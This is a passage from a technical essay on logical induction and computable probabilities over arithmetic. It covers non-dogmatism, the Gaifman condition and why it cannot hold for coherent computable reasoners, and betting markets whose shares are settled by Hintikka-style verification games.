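Some theories need infinitely many axioms, and such a theory can have probability zero even if each axiom has a reasonable probability. If a reasoner treated the axioms of ZFC as independent coin flips, the probability that the first n all hold would be 2^(−n), which tends to zero as n grows.

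*Uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out. Suppose that a program can list the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and that adding all of them to Γ creates no contradiction. Then for some ε > 0, P∞(φₙ) is at least ε for every n. For example, suppose Γ has no axioms beyond those of logic, the language includes a symbol for set membership, and φₙ is the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the theorem gives a positive probability that all of its axioms hold together.

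The theorem applies only to lists that a program can produce, and no program can list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If Γ is PA, each true sentence has a positive limiting probability, but the completion that contains exactly the true sentences has probability zero.

To see why, suppose P∞ gave the true completion some positive probability q. Let cₙ be the conjunction of the first n true sentences. Only the true completion contains every cₙ, so P∞(cₙ) falls towards q as n grows, and for some n it is below 2q. Given this cₙ, the true completion has probability above 1/2, so a sentence is true exactly when its probability given cₙ is above 1/2. Since P∞ is limit computable, a program that may revise its answers could use this test to identify every arithmetical truth. That is impossible, because anything limit computable is definable in arithmetic and, by Tarski's theorem, arithmetical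 truth is not.

### Conditioning on an independent sentence

Because every independent sentence keeps a positive limiting probability, one can ask what the inductor's probabilities would be if the sentence were true. The probability of φ given ψ on day n is the usual ratio,

Pₙ(φ given ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ),

except that Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. The cap is needed because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 while ψ costs only 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 1,200%.

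Despite such early mistakes, the conditional prices form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom. Conditioning an inductor over PA can therefore produce an inductor over PA plus "PA is consistent", or one over PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Each has all the guarantees of a logical inductor over its own axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues note in their shorter paper that non-dogmatic beliefs are easy to condition in this way, whereas dogmatic ones can cause problems. If the probability of ψ tended to zero, the conditional price would be a ratio of two numbers that both tend to zero.

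One can also condition on infinitely many sentences by using the first n of them on day n, so one can start with no axioms. The post *What are universal inductors again* describes a *universal inductor*, which gives probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s and receives no proofs. To turn it into an inductor for PA or ZFC, one matches each bit with a sentence and conditions on the bits for the theorems proved so far.

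Independent sentences can also represent observations. Suppose the language contains symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that Γ's axioms never mention, each of which could represent the outcome of an experiment. Γ settles none of them. For any sequence of outcomes that a program could print, uniform non-dogmatism implies that the probability of the first n outcomes never falls below some ε > 0. This probability cannot increase with n, so it converges to a positive number, and the ratio between successive values tends to 1. That ratio is the probability of the next outcome given all the earlier ones, so after conditioning on enough of the sequence, P∞ assigns the next outcome a probability close to 1.

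Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that P∞ gives every finite string of outcomes at least a fixed fraction of the probability it gets from a *universal semimeasure*, an uncomputable standard for predicting sequences that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964. The reverse is false, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode completions of PA, and the semimeasure gives that set none.

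### The consistency of PA

PA neither proves nor refutes the true sentence "PA is consistent", so by non-dogmatism any logical inductor over PA assigns it a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The inductor does much better on finite versions of the claim. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and consider

"no proof of 0 = 1 from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols".

For each n, PA proves this sentence, because checking every proof up to a given length is a finite task. The sentence is also quick to write down, since it contains the definition of f rather than the value f(n). Provability induction therefore applies, so the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $1. With f(n) = Ack(n, n), the sentence for n = 4 already covers proofs far too long for any computer to check.

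For any specified length, the inductor thus becomes nearly certain that PA has no contradiction of that length, yet it never becomes certain that PA has no contradiction at all. Both can hold because every completion in the lottery contains all the finite claims, but some also contain "PA is inconsistent". These completions describe non-standard models, and no theorem of PA excludes them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to a philosopher who starts talking about non-standard numbers when asked whether PA is consistent in general.

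The framework gives some information about how individual cases relate to the general claim. PA proves "if 41 passes the check, some number passes", so limit coherence makes "some number passes" at least as probable as "41 passes the check". Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore slightly overstate their objection that the framework ignores "some" and "every" and so gives no such information. However, the inductor lacks a step from all the individual cases together to the general claim, and no computable reasoner can take that step every time it would be correct.

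The result about finite proofs extends to stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, the probability that an inductor over PA assigns on day n to ZFC having no contradiction within f(n) symbols tends to 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive by itself, because a program could do as well by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But that program would be wrong about every inconsistent theory until a contradiction was found. For any sequence of inconsistent theories that an efficient program can write out, a logical inductor's day-n probability that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1, however long the contradictions are.

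### Programs that never halt

"PA is consistent" is equivalent to the claim that a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 never halts. The same pattern holds for other programs. In each row of the table, an efficient program writes out a sequence of programs with their inputs, and f is any computable function.

| Programs in the sequence | Sentence about the nth program | Its price on day n |
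|---|---|---|
| all of them halt | "it halts" | tends to $1 |
| none halts, and Γ proves this for each one | "it halts" | tends to $0 |
| none halts, whether or not Γ can prove it | "it halts within f(n) steps" | tends to $0 |

The last row is the theorem on *learning not to anticipate halting*. For each n, a proof in Γ can refute the sentence by tracing the program's first f(n) steps, so this theorem also follows from provability induction.

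The sequence may also repeat a single program, such as the 215-state Turing machine that halts only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, then on day n, for large n, an inductor over PA gives "this machine halts within Ack(n, n) steps" a probability close to 0. But PA cannot refute "this machine halts", which sets no limit on the number of steps, so the probability of that sentence converges to something above 0.

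Garrabrant and colleagues put such programs in a "don't hold your breath" category, along with some programs that do eventually halt. This is probably enough for most practical purposes, because a program that will not halt within any number of steps one can specify can be treated as one that never halts. The remaining probability matters only to someone who wants to know whether the program ever halts, with no limit on the number of steps.

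### How much the criterion leaves open

For a single independent sentence, the logical induction criterion requires little more than a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. For any such sentence φ and any fraction a in that range, some logical inductor gives φ a limiting probability of exactly a.

To build it, take the usual construction, in which one combined trader includes budgeted versions of all the efficient traders, and add a further trader called the steward. When the price of φ is p, the steward buys a − p shares if p is below a, and sells p − a shares if p is above a. To keep track of its results, multiply its net worth if φ is true by a, multiply its net worth if φ is false by 1 − a, and add the two. Each day's trade changes this score by

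(a − p) · [a(1 − p) − (1 − a)p] = (a − p)².

The score therefore never falls. It also never exceeds $3. The construction sets prices so that all the traders together gain less than $1 in any world, and the traders other than the steward never lose more than $2 in total in any plausible world. The squares (a − p)² add up to at most 3 over all days, so p must tend to a, and p can differ from a by 10 cents or more on at most 300 days.

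The market is still a logical inductor because the steward's losses are also limited (to at most $27 if a is 0.9). An efficient trader that exploited the market would therefore give the enlarged combined trader unlimited gains, which the construction makes impossible. The builder needs to know that φ is independent, because if Γ later proved φ, the steward would keep selling shares whenever the price was above a, and its losses could grow without limit.

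The same idea works for several sentences at once. For any probability distribution over the completions of Γ, any finite list of sentences and any margin of error, some logical inductor has limiting probabilities within that margin of the distribution's probabilities for every sentence on the list. In this sense, the limits of logical inductors are dense among the coherent distributions. For most distributions, no logical inductor has limits that match on every sentence, because there are only countably many programs and uncountably many distributions.

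One logical inductor over PA can converge to a probability of 99% for "PA is consistent", and another can converge to 1%. For both, the probability assigned on day n to "PA has no contradiction within Ack(n, n) symbols" approaches 100% as n grows, and no efficient trader can exploit either of them. Most mathematicians would say the second is badly wrong about PA, but the logical induction criterion gives no reason to prefer the first.

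Any two inductors both give an independent sentence a positive probability, so the ratio between their probabilities is finite. It is less clear whether one bound on this ratio holds for all sentences. In his post *Universal Inductors*, Scott Garrabrant asks whether, for any two universal inductors, there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, in the limit, each gives every finite string at least ε times the probability the other gives it.

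Even for a particular inductor, we generally can't determine the limiting probability of a never-settled sentence from the inductor's prices. Mercier and colleagues raise this objection to limit computable probabilities in general. When a program approximates a number from below, each value it produces is a lower bound on that number. Approximations to a limit computable probability come with no such guarantee in either direction. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve with more data. Mercier and colleagues conclude that, for finite reasoners, a probability they can compute only in the limit is as useless as one that arithmetic cannot define at all.

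## Can a computable reasoner come to believe every true universal sentence?

A logical inductor over PA becomes nearly certain of every finite version of "PA is consistent" but never of the sentence itself. One might reasonably want a reasoner that accepts each instance of a universal sentence to accept the universal sentence too.

Haim Gaifman introduced a requirement of this kind in 1964, and two years later Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it the *Gaifman condition*. If ψ(n) stands for "the number n has the property", the condition is

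Pr(every number has the property) = the limit, as n grows, of Pr(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

An equivalent version for "some" replaces "and" with "or". For a fair coin tossed forever, the chance that the first n tosses all land heads is 2^(−n), which tends to 0. The condition therefore gives "every toss lands heads" probability 0 and "some toss lands tails" probability 1.

In arithmetic, the Gaifman condition has a much stronger effect. If a Π1 sentence is true, PA proves each of its instances, so a reasoner whose limiting probabilities respect PA assigns probability 1 to every finite conjunction of instances. The condition then requires probability 1 for the universal sentence, whether or not PA proves it. "PA is consistent" would have to get probability 1, so an inductor that converges to 1% or 99% on that sentence violates the condition. A reasoner that meets the condition must match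 the truth about the ordinary numbers, even where no proof exists.

### Learning from instances

The main attraction of the condition is that it lets a reasoner learn general claims from examples. Suppose someone numbers all the ravens and gives "every raven is black" an initial probability of 10%. After n black ravens, conditioning gives

Pr(all black, given that the first n are black) = 0.10 / Pr(the first n are black).

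Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards 0.10 as n grows, so the reasoner becomes certain that all ravens are black. Without the condition, the denominator could level off at 0.40, and the reasoner's probability that all ravens are black would never rise above 25%, however many black ravens it saw. The other 75% would belong to possibilities in which every numbered raven is black but some raven is not.

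That sounds absurd for ravens, but the non-standard models in which "PA is inconsistent" holds are possibilities of exactly this sort.

The Gaifman condition is also stronger than *countable additivity*, the usual rule that the probability of infinitely many events all happening is the limit of the probabilities that the first n happen. The limiting probabilities of a logical inductor correspond to a countably additive probability distribution over completions of PA, so the right-hand side of the Gaifman condition is the probability that a completion drawn from this distribution contains every ψ(n). Some completions contain every ψ(n) and also "not every number has the property", so the left-hand side can be smaller. The condition requires such completions to have a total probability of 0.

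Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition holds if every possible world in the lottery contains only objects that have names in the language. They consider this a natural assumption about observations. Under it, "all swans are white" just means that the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on. Even someone who thinks the universe contains too many things to number might accept this assumption, because the things anyone will observe can be numbered.

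### Worlds that agree about arithmetic

*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) developed the idea for a language that combines arithmetic with symbols for observations, such as "toss n lands heads". It assigns probabilities over worlds that share the same ordinary natural numbers and differ only in the observations, so every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 from the start.

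Suppose a reasoner in this setting sees the tosses one by one and conditions on each. Gaifman and Snir prove that, with probability 1, its probability for any hypothesis in the language tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. They call this an "inner" answer, because "with probability 1" refers to the reasoner's own initial probabilities. A reasoner that starts out certain that the coin is fair gives "every toss lands heads" a probability of 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will converge to the truth if the coin does always land heads.

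No program can compute these probabilities. Call a probability *definable* if some formula of arithmetic specifies its values to any desired accuracy. Gaifman and Snir point out that their probabilities are never even definable. A sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when it has probability 1, so defining the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

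They therefore classify a probability by its values on simple statements about observations, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 lands tails". These values determine all the others, and for a fair coin they are trivial to compute. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part then covers only statements with no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, although arithmetic was included in the language to give probabilities to more complicated hypotheses.

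Even by the more lenient standard, a definable probability must rule out something possible. Consider the hypothesis

"toss n lands heads exactly when n is the code number of a true sentence of arithmetic".

Arithmetic cannot define truth, but one sentence of the larger language can express the hypothesis that each toss lands heads exactly when its corresponding sentence is true. It does this by listing the rules the tosses must follow, such as that the toss for "φ and ψ" lands heads exactly when the tosses for φ and for ψ both do. If a definable probability gave this hypothesis a positive value, then sentence n would be true exactly when "the hypothesis holds and toss n lands heads" had positive probability. This would again define truth, which arithmetic cannot do.

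Every definable probability therefore gives the hypothesis 0, although some sequence of tosses fits it. No run of tosses could raise that probability for a reasoner who started at 0. Gaifman and Snir show that one can always make a definable probability less dogmatic by making it more complex, but none avoids the problem entirely.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) look for initial probabilities that satisfy the Gaifman condition and are non-dogmatic. They connect non-dogmatism with Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event singled out in advance with probability 0 will not happen. It follows that anything possible should have a positive probability.

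How much this demands depends on what counts as possible. The strong version requires positive probability for every sentence that holds in some model, and Hutter and colleagues show that this contradicts the Gaifman condition. For example, "PA is inconsistent" holds in some model of PA, so for a reasoner who accepts PA, the strong version requires the sentence to have positive probability, while the Gaifman condition requires probability 0. A weaker version requires positive probability only for sentences that hold in some model where names in the language are enough to tell different functions apart. For arithmetic, this has much the same effect as excluding models with extra, unnamed elements.

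We can satisfy both the weaker version and the Gaifman condition in a simple way, by listing all the sentences that hold in some model of the permitted kind, picking such a model for each, and giving the nth model a weight of 2^(−n). No program could carry this out, because no program can determine which sentences belong on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues note, citing work by Will Sawin and Abram Demski, that Hutter and colleagues' probabilities have no computable approximation.

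### The collapse into truth

Gaifman and Snir put arithmetical truth into their worlds from the beginning. Mercier and colleagues prove that the Gaifman condition has the same result for a reasoner that starts with PA alone. Suppose Pr meets three conditions:

- If PA proves φ, then Pr(φ) = 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then Pr(φ or ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ).
- Pr satisfies the Gaifman condition.

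Then Pr(φ) is 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one. (Their statement of the theorem has a misprint in the second condition, with a product in place of the sum.)

The proof starts with the simplest sentences and adds one quantifier at a time:

1. If a finite calculation decides a sentence, PA proves it or refutes it correctly, so its probability is already 1 or 0 as it should be.
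2. Suppose "some number has the property" is true because 41 has it. The sentence "41 has the property" has one quantifier fewer, so by the previous stage its probability is 1. It implies that some number has the property, so that sentence also has probability 1.
3. Suppose "some number has the property" is false. Then ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on are all false, and by the previous stage each has probability 0. "ψ(0) or … or ψ(n)" therefore has probability 0 for every n, and by the Gaifman condition so does "some number has the property".
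4. "Every number has the property" is the negation of "some number lacks the property", so its probability is correct too.

Only the third step uses the Gaifman condition, which takes care of the false Σ1 sentences that PA cannot refute.

Goodstein's theorem, a true Π2 sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, shows how the stages build on each other. For each starting number, the claim that the sequence eventually reaches 0 is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it and it has probability 1. Any finite conjunction of these claims then also has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition, so does the theorem.

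The collapse also follows from countable additivity. For each property, the Gaifman condition assigns probability 0 to the completions that contain every instance but deny the universal sentence. Arithmetic can express only countably many properties, so these completions together also have probability 0. By the same induction, the only remaining completion is the set of true sentences, which therefore has probability 1.

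Mercier and colleagues conclude from Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines such a Pr. Therefore, no program can compute it or converge to it by revising its answers. A reasoner with these probabilities would never be uncertain about a sentence of arithmetic, so it would have no use for them there. It could still be uncertain about ravens or coins.

Gaifman and Snir found that a program can get the Σ1 and Π1 sentences right only if it may revise its answers. Such a program is enough if the probabilities of simple statements about observations are computable. They also found that each further alternation of "some" and "every" raises the difficulty by another level, so no single level covers all of arithmetic.

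### Asking for Π1 sentences only

A weaker version of the condition covers only Π1 sentences, requiring the reasoner's probability for every true Π1 sentence to tend to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues include this version in their list of desirable properties. On its own, it is easy to satisfy, because the reasoner can give every Π1 sentence a probability of 1 until a counterexample turns up.

In July 2013, at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that the same reasoner has a problem if it also has beliefs about Π2 sentences. According to the abstract in *New report*, the MIRI post that released their write-up, a reasoner that converges to 1 on true Π1 sentences and has "some plausible coherence properties" must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

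The only coherence condition the argument requires is that when PA proves two sentences incompatible, their limiting probabilities add up to at most 1. Suppose a program computes the reasoner's probabilities for each day, these probabilities converge to P∞, and P∞ is 1 for every true Π1 sentence.

1. Take a false Π2 sentence, "for every x, some y passes". It has a counterexample, say 41. "No y passes when x is 41" is then a true Π1 sentence, with a limiting probability of 1. PA proves that the two sentences are incompatible, so the false Π2 sentence has a limiting probability of 0.
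2. Suppose every true Π2 sentence had a limiting probability of at least some fixed ε > 0. A program could then answer "true" on each day that a sentence's probability was above ε/2, and "false" on every other day. For every Π2 sentence, its answers would eventually settle on the right one.
3. No program can do this, because the Π2 questions are not limit computable. So for every ε, however small, some true Π2 sentence has a limiting probability below ε.

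With Gödel's device for self-reference, we can even write down a true Π2 sentence whose limiting probability is exactly 0. Let q be a program that takes an input k = 1, 2, 3, … and looks through the reasoner's probabilities on day k, day k + 1 and so on. It halts when it finds a day on which the reasoner gives the sentence

"q halts on every input"

a probability below 1/k.

If q ran forever on some input k, the sentence would be false, and its probability would be at least 1/k on every day from day k onwards. But false Π2 sentences have a limiting probability of 0, so this is impossible. Therefore q halts on every input, and the sentence is true. This also means that, for every k, the reasoner's probability for the sentence falls below 1/k on some day after day k. Since the probability converges, its limit must be 0.

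Such sentences can be short because the sentence is not much longer than the reasoner's program. People who knew that the reasoner met the conditions could follow this proof and see that q always halts, while the reasoner became certain of the opposite.

For each particular k, PA proves that q halts on input k, using the record of the run. If the reasoner also gives PA's theorems a limiting probability of 1, it therefore becomes certain that q halts on 1, on 2, on 3 and so on, but also that q fails to halt on some input. The condition on Π1 sentences was supposed to prevent this sort of failure to generalise, but here it causes one for a Π2 sentence.

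A logical inductor over PA makes a milder mistake. It gives some true Π1 sentences a limiting probability below 1, but it never gives a true sentence a limiting probability of 0, so later information could still raise that probability.

### Full coherence makes it impossible

Sawin and Demski's theorem does not rule out reasoners with very weak coherence. One such reasoner assigns probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence and 0 to every other sentence, including the true ones. A program can converge to these values, and the probabilities of incompatible sentences never add up to more than 1.

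A computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit cannot come to believe every true universal sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues state that computability, coherence in the limit and the Gaifman condition for Π1 sentences cannot all hold.

A sentence is Σ2 if it has the form "for some x, every y passes". Suppose a program's probabilities converge to a coherent P∞ that assigns probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. Then P∞ also assigns probability 1 to every true Σ2 sentence, because each follows from a true Π1 sentence about a particular x.

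We next build a completion of PA from P∞, as in the proof that no program computes coherent probabilities. Here the program has only approximations to P∞, so it may have to revise its choices. The final completion contains every true Σ2 sentence, since the negation of such a sentence has probability 0.

Self-reference gives a Σ2 sentence σ that PA proves equivalent to "from some day on, the program always answers 'no' to σ".

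- If the program settles on "no", σ is true, so the completion contains it. But then the program should have settled on "yes".
- If the program settles on "yes", the completion contains σ. It also contains the true Σ2 sentence "from some day on, the program always answers 'yes' to σ". PA proves that these two sentences are incompatible, so the completion is inconsistent.

Either way there is a contradiction, so no such reasoner exists.

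### Replacing truth with provability

Mercier and colleagues respond by giving up the Gaifman condition and keeping the other two, which depend only on what PA proves. Logicians call probabilities coherent if they meet these two conditions. Some coherent probabilities are limit computable, including the mixtures of completions that Mercier and colleagues construct.

Abram Demski had already described a more flexible example in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), a prior built from randomly drawn sentences. Eisenstat's construction resembles this prior, whose probabilities a program can approximate. The forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version, by Demski, Benja Fallenstein and the post's author, that draws random programs instead of sentences. One short program can print infinitely many axioms, which would take infinitely many draws if each were drawn as a sentence.

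No program can compute coherent probabilities exactly, or even to arbitrary accuracy. Mercier and colleagues show that one-sided approximation is impossible too. Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds that converge to Pr(φ) for every sentence φ. It could then do the same for Pr(¬φ) and subtract those bounds from 1 to get falling upper bounds on Pr(φ). For example, if Pr(φ) is at least 0.29 and Pr(¬φ) is at least 0.70, then Pr(φ) is between 0.29 and 0.30. By waiting until the two bounds were close enough, the program could compute Pr(φ) to arbitrary accuracy, which is impossible.

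Conditional probabilities are ratios of two limit computable numbers, so they are limit computable too whenever the denominator is positive. But convergence to a coherent limit is a weak requirement because, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out, it doesn't constrain the probabilities on any particular day. The same weakness led to the Benford test.

Logical induction handles this by setting separate requirements for the daily prices and for their limit. A program computes each day's prices, so they cannot be fully coherent. On some days, the prices of φ and ¬φ might add up to $1.03. The limit P∞ is coherent, so no program computes it. The results on calibration and on learning patterns cover something that coherence in the limit does not, which is the price of the nth sentence on day n.

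The inductor fails the Gaifman condition because, by non-dogmatism, a true Π1 sentence reaches a limiting probability of 1 only if the inductor's theory proves it. A stronger theory proves more of these sentences, but not all of them. An inductor over ZFC becomes certain that PA is consistent, because ZFC proves it, but never becomes certain that ZFC is consistent.

### Which requirements can go together

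Non-dogmatism can mean that every sentence PA does not refute keeps a positive probability, which is the strict sense that logical inductors satisfy, or only that every true sentence does. Garrabrant and colleagues report Sawin and Demski's result as a conflict between computability, non-dogmatism, the Gaifman condition and a very weak form of coherence. Under the strict sense, the conflict arises without computability, since "PA is inconsistent" would need both a positive probability and a probability of 0. The result is more informative under the weaker sense, because the conflict then depends on computability.

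In the table below, "computable" means that a program produces daily probabilities that converge to the reasoner's limiting probabilities. "Gaifman" means that every true Π1 sentence gets a limiting probability of 1.

| Requirements on the limiting probabilities | Can they hold together? | Example or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Computable, coherent, strictly non-dogmatic | yes | a logical inductor over PA |
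| Computable, coherent, Gaifman | no | a completion of PA would contain two incompatible sentences |
| Computable, weakly coherent, Gaifman | yes, but some true Π2 sentence gets 0 | 1 for true Π1 sentences, 0 for all others |
| Computable, Gaifman, positive for every true sentence | yes, but not even weakly coherent | 1 for true Π1 sentences, 0 for false ones, 1/2 for all others |
| Coherent, Gaifman, positive for every true sentence | yes, but not computable | 1 for every true sentence, 0 for every false one |
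| Weakly coherent, Gaifman, strictly non-dogmatic | no | "PA is inconsistent" would need both 0 and more than 0 |

The fourth row is incoherent because it assigns probability 1/2 to a false Π2 sentence and probability 1 to the Π1 sentence that describes its counterexample, although the two sentences are incompatible.

Whether an inductor's failure to meet the Gaifman condition counts as a fault depends partly on what a standard of rationality is for. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that real reasoners have no obligation to do what no computable reasoner can do. On this view, nobody can criticise a reasoner for lacking computable, coherent probabilities that also meet the Gaifman condition. It is still fair to demand coherence in the limit, because a program can produce prices that converge to a coherent limit, but not full coherence on every day, which no program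 can achieve.

Lopez-Wild contrasts this with the position of the philosopher Jennifer Carr, who defends the study of ideal reasoners with no limits on computation. Someone who agrees with Carr can still hold that an ideal reasoner would believe every true universal sentence. The theorems then show how far any computable reasoner must fall short of this ideal, and that moving partway towards it can make matters worse. A computable reasoner that is certain of every true Π1 sentence is incoherent, and if it still satisfies even a weak form of coherence, it is also certain that some true Π2 sentence is false.

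## Can one bet on truth when no proof will ever come?

In logical induction, bets pay out when a chosen theory proves a sentence. A bookmaker could try to do without a theory and settle bets by checking cases one at a time.

A bookmaker can take bets on "a large asteroid will one day hit the Earth" by selling a share that pays $1 on the day of the impact. A bet on "no large asteroid will ever hit the Earth" is harder to settle, because nothing will ever confirm it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a share that pays $1 immediately, which the holder must return if an asteroid hits. If the chance of an eventual impact is 20%, then, ignoring interest, the share in an impact is worth 20 cents and the share in no impact is worth 80 cents, because its holder has a 20% chance of having to return the dollar.

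The same two contracts cover Σ1 and Π1 sentences of arithmetic. A share in "PA is consistent" pays $1 now, and since PA is consistent, nobody will ever have grounds to reclaim it. A trader who bought the share at 90 cents would gain 10 cents at once and keep them, so traders should bid the price up towards $1. The price in a logical inductor over PA never gets that high. But the holder can't safely spend the dollar, because no finite amount of checking shows that the bookmaker won't reclaim it.

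Neither contract works for "there are infinitely many primes", an example from *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir's plainer account of the same work. The sentence says that for every x, some prime y is larger than x. Finding the prime 1009 confirms this only for x up to 1008, and a long search that finds no prime above some number doesn't refute it, since the next prime may be further on. PA does prove the sentence, so bets in a logical inductor over PA can pay out on that proof, but a bookmaker who only checks cases will never see an event that settles the bet.

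### Paying a little more each day

The bookmaker could try to approximate truth by checking the sentence on day t using only numbers up to t. If the sentence holds when restricted to those numbers, the holder of the bet gets $1 for the day. The next day, the bookmaker takes it back and checks a larger range. One might hope that the daily payment eventually settles at $1 for true sentences and $0 for false ones.

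Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh refute this with the sentence

"some x is at least as large as every y".

The sentence "There is a largest number" is false, but it is true in every window of numbers from 0 to t, where t is the largest. The holder therefore has a dollar every day forever.

They picture an endless grid in which the cell in row x and column y is black if x is at least as large as y, and white otherwise. Row 3, for example, is black in columns 0 to 3 and white after that. No row is entirely black, but in any square window cut from the corner of the grid, the last row is.

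Changing the schedule of payments wouldn't help. Let v(t, φ) be the payment on day t for a sentence φ, and suppose a program computes v. A lemma by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh states that if the bookmaker takes bets on all Σ4 sentences or on all Π4 sentences (both kinds have four alternating quantifiers), v(t, φ) cannot tend to 1 for every true sentence and to 0 for every false one.

The proof counts quantifiers. "v(t, φ) tends to 1" means:

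for every k, there is a day T such that, on every day t from T onwards, v(t, φ) is within 1/k of 1.

That is a Π3 sentence, with three alternating quantifiers. If the payments worked, every Σ4 sentence would be equivalent to a Π3 sentence of this form. Repeating this reduction would remove quantifiers from longer sentences, so a single formula would define truth for all of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

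The lemma also covers *scoring rules*, which score a stated probability p as log p if the sentence is true and log(1 − p) if it is false. Forecasters like these rules because stating their honest probability maximizes their expected score. For the same reason as before, no program can produce scores that converge to the right values for all these sentences.

The argument needs only two quantifiers, as in the sentence about primes, rather than four. If the payments converged, a program could answer "true" whenever the day's payment was above 50 cents and "false" otherwise, and its answers would settle on the right one. *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) sets out Gold and Putnam's result that no program can do this for every Π2 question, so the bookmaker's payments can't converge for all of them.

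### A share as the right to play a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose to sell something other than a stream of payments. A share in a sentence becomes the right to play one side of a game about it, for a prize of $1. The game comes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who used it to explain what quantifiers mean. The holder of the share plays the Verifier, who tries to show that the sentence is true, against a Falsifier:

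- If the sentence begins with "some x", the Verifier picks a finite set of numbers. The sentence then shrinks to the claim that at least one of those numbers works.
- If it begins with "every y", the Falsifier picks a finite set, and the sentence shrinks to the claim that all of those numbers work.
- When no quantifiers remain, a calculation shows whether the sentence is true. The Verifier wins the dollar if it is, and the Falsifier wins it if not.

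The holder of a share in a "some" sentence may exchange it for a more specific claim they choose, while the holder of a share in an "every" sentence must accept whichever cases the opponent picks.

In the example, the holder of "some x is at least as large as every y" has to move first. Suppose they pick 10 and 1,000. Their share turns into a share in

"10 is at least as large as every y, or 1,000 is at least as large as every y".

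The opponent now picks 1,001 as the challenge to both halves. This leaves "10 ≥ 1,001 or 1,000 ≥ 1,001", which is false, so the opponent takes the dollar. The holder would have lost with any finite set, because the opponent can always add one to its largest member.

Swapping the quantifiers changes who wins. In "for every y, some x is at least as large", the opponent moves first. If they pick 7 and 400, the holder replies with 400, which is at least as large as both. The daily windows went wrong because they fixed the limit on y before anyone looked for an x. In effect, they tested this true sentence instead of the false one, "some x is at least as large as every y".

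Hintikka's players name a single number at each turn. If they could name a finite set instead, they could use evidence that narrows the answer down without identifying it. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* gives the example of a parent who has two children and mentions having a boy and a girl. This doesn't reveal whether the boy is the elder or the younger child. A player who had to name one child as a boy would still be right only half the time, but a player who could name both would be sure to win.

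In an earlier version of the scheme, the two sides played repeatedly, and the prize was reassigned each time. A share whose value runs $1, $0, $1, $1, $0 and so on has no obvious worth, and its holder never really owns the money, so it is impossible to tell which traders are solvent. In the published version, the two sides therefore play only once for each share.

### What the prices follow

The traders in this market are programs that run in polynomial time, as in logical induction. Each has a part that trades and a part that plays. The market pairs a trader that buys φ at 30 cents with one that buys ¬φ at 70 cents. Together they put up a dollar, and their playing parts compete for it. A trader can spend only its own money, so bad players go broke and good ones gain influence.

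Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no trader can exploit the market's prices, with gains and losses counted in cash. As a group, the traders hold as many shares in φ as in ¬φ, so they win exactly as many games as they lose. The price of every sentence also converges, for the same reason as in logical induction.

Their main result concerns what they call constructive truth. A sentence is *constructively true* if a single program playing as Verifier beats every program playing as Falsifier, and *constructively false* if a single Falsifier program beats every Verifier program. They prove that the price of a constructively true sentence tends to $1 and that of a constructively false one to $0. If the price of a constructively true sentence kept falling below 95 cents, a trader with the winning program could buy each time, play, and collect the dollar.

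This argument has a gap because the rules let a player pass while it works out its next move, and they don't stop it from passing forever. Someone who buys the false sentence "some x is at least as large as every y" can avoid losing by never naming an x. The opponent has a winning program but never gets to use it, and the opponent's money stays tied up in the game. The argument works for a true Σ1 sentence, where the holder can win without waiting for the opponent to move.

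The theorem cannot be fully repaired. For every sentence with two quantifiers, one side has a winning program. Suppose the sentence is "some x passes with every y". If it is true because 41 works, a program that always answers "41" wins as Verifier, and that program exists even if nobody knows the number. If the sentence is false, a Falsifier program wins by searching, for each x it is given, until it finds a y that fails. The theorem would therefore imply that the prices of all these sentences converge to their truth values. Since a program computes the prices, the Π2 questions would then be limit computable, and they are not. A deadline for each move would prevent stalling, but a player with a winning program would then sometimes lose because its search had not finished.

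With three quantifiers, truth and constructive truth come apart. Thierry Coquand's slides *A Semantics of Evidence for Classical Arithmetic* give the game "some n has f(n) ≤ f(m) for every m", where f is a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The claim is that f takes a lowest value somewhere, which is obviously true. To turn it into a single sentence, let the Falsifier choose f:

"for every f on a certain list of simple programs, some n has f(n) ≤ f(m) for every m".

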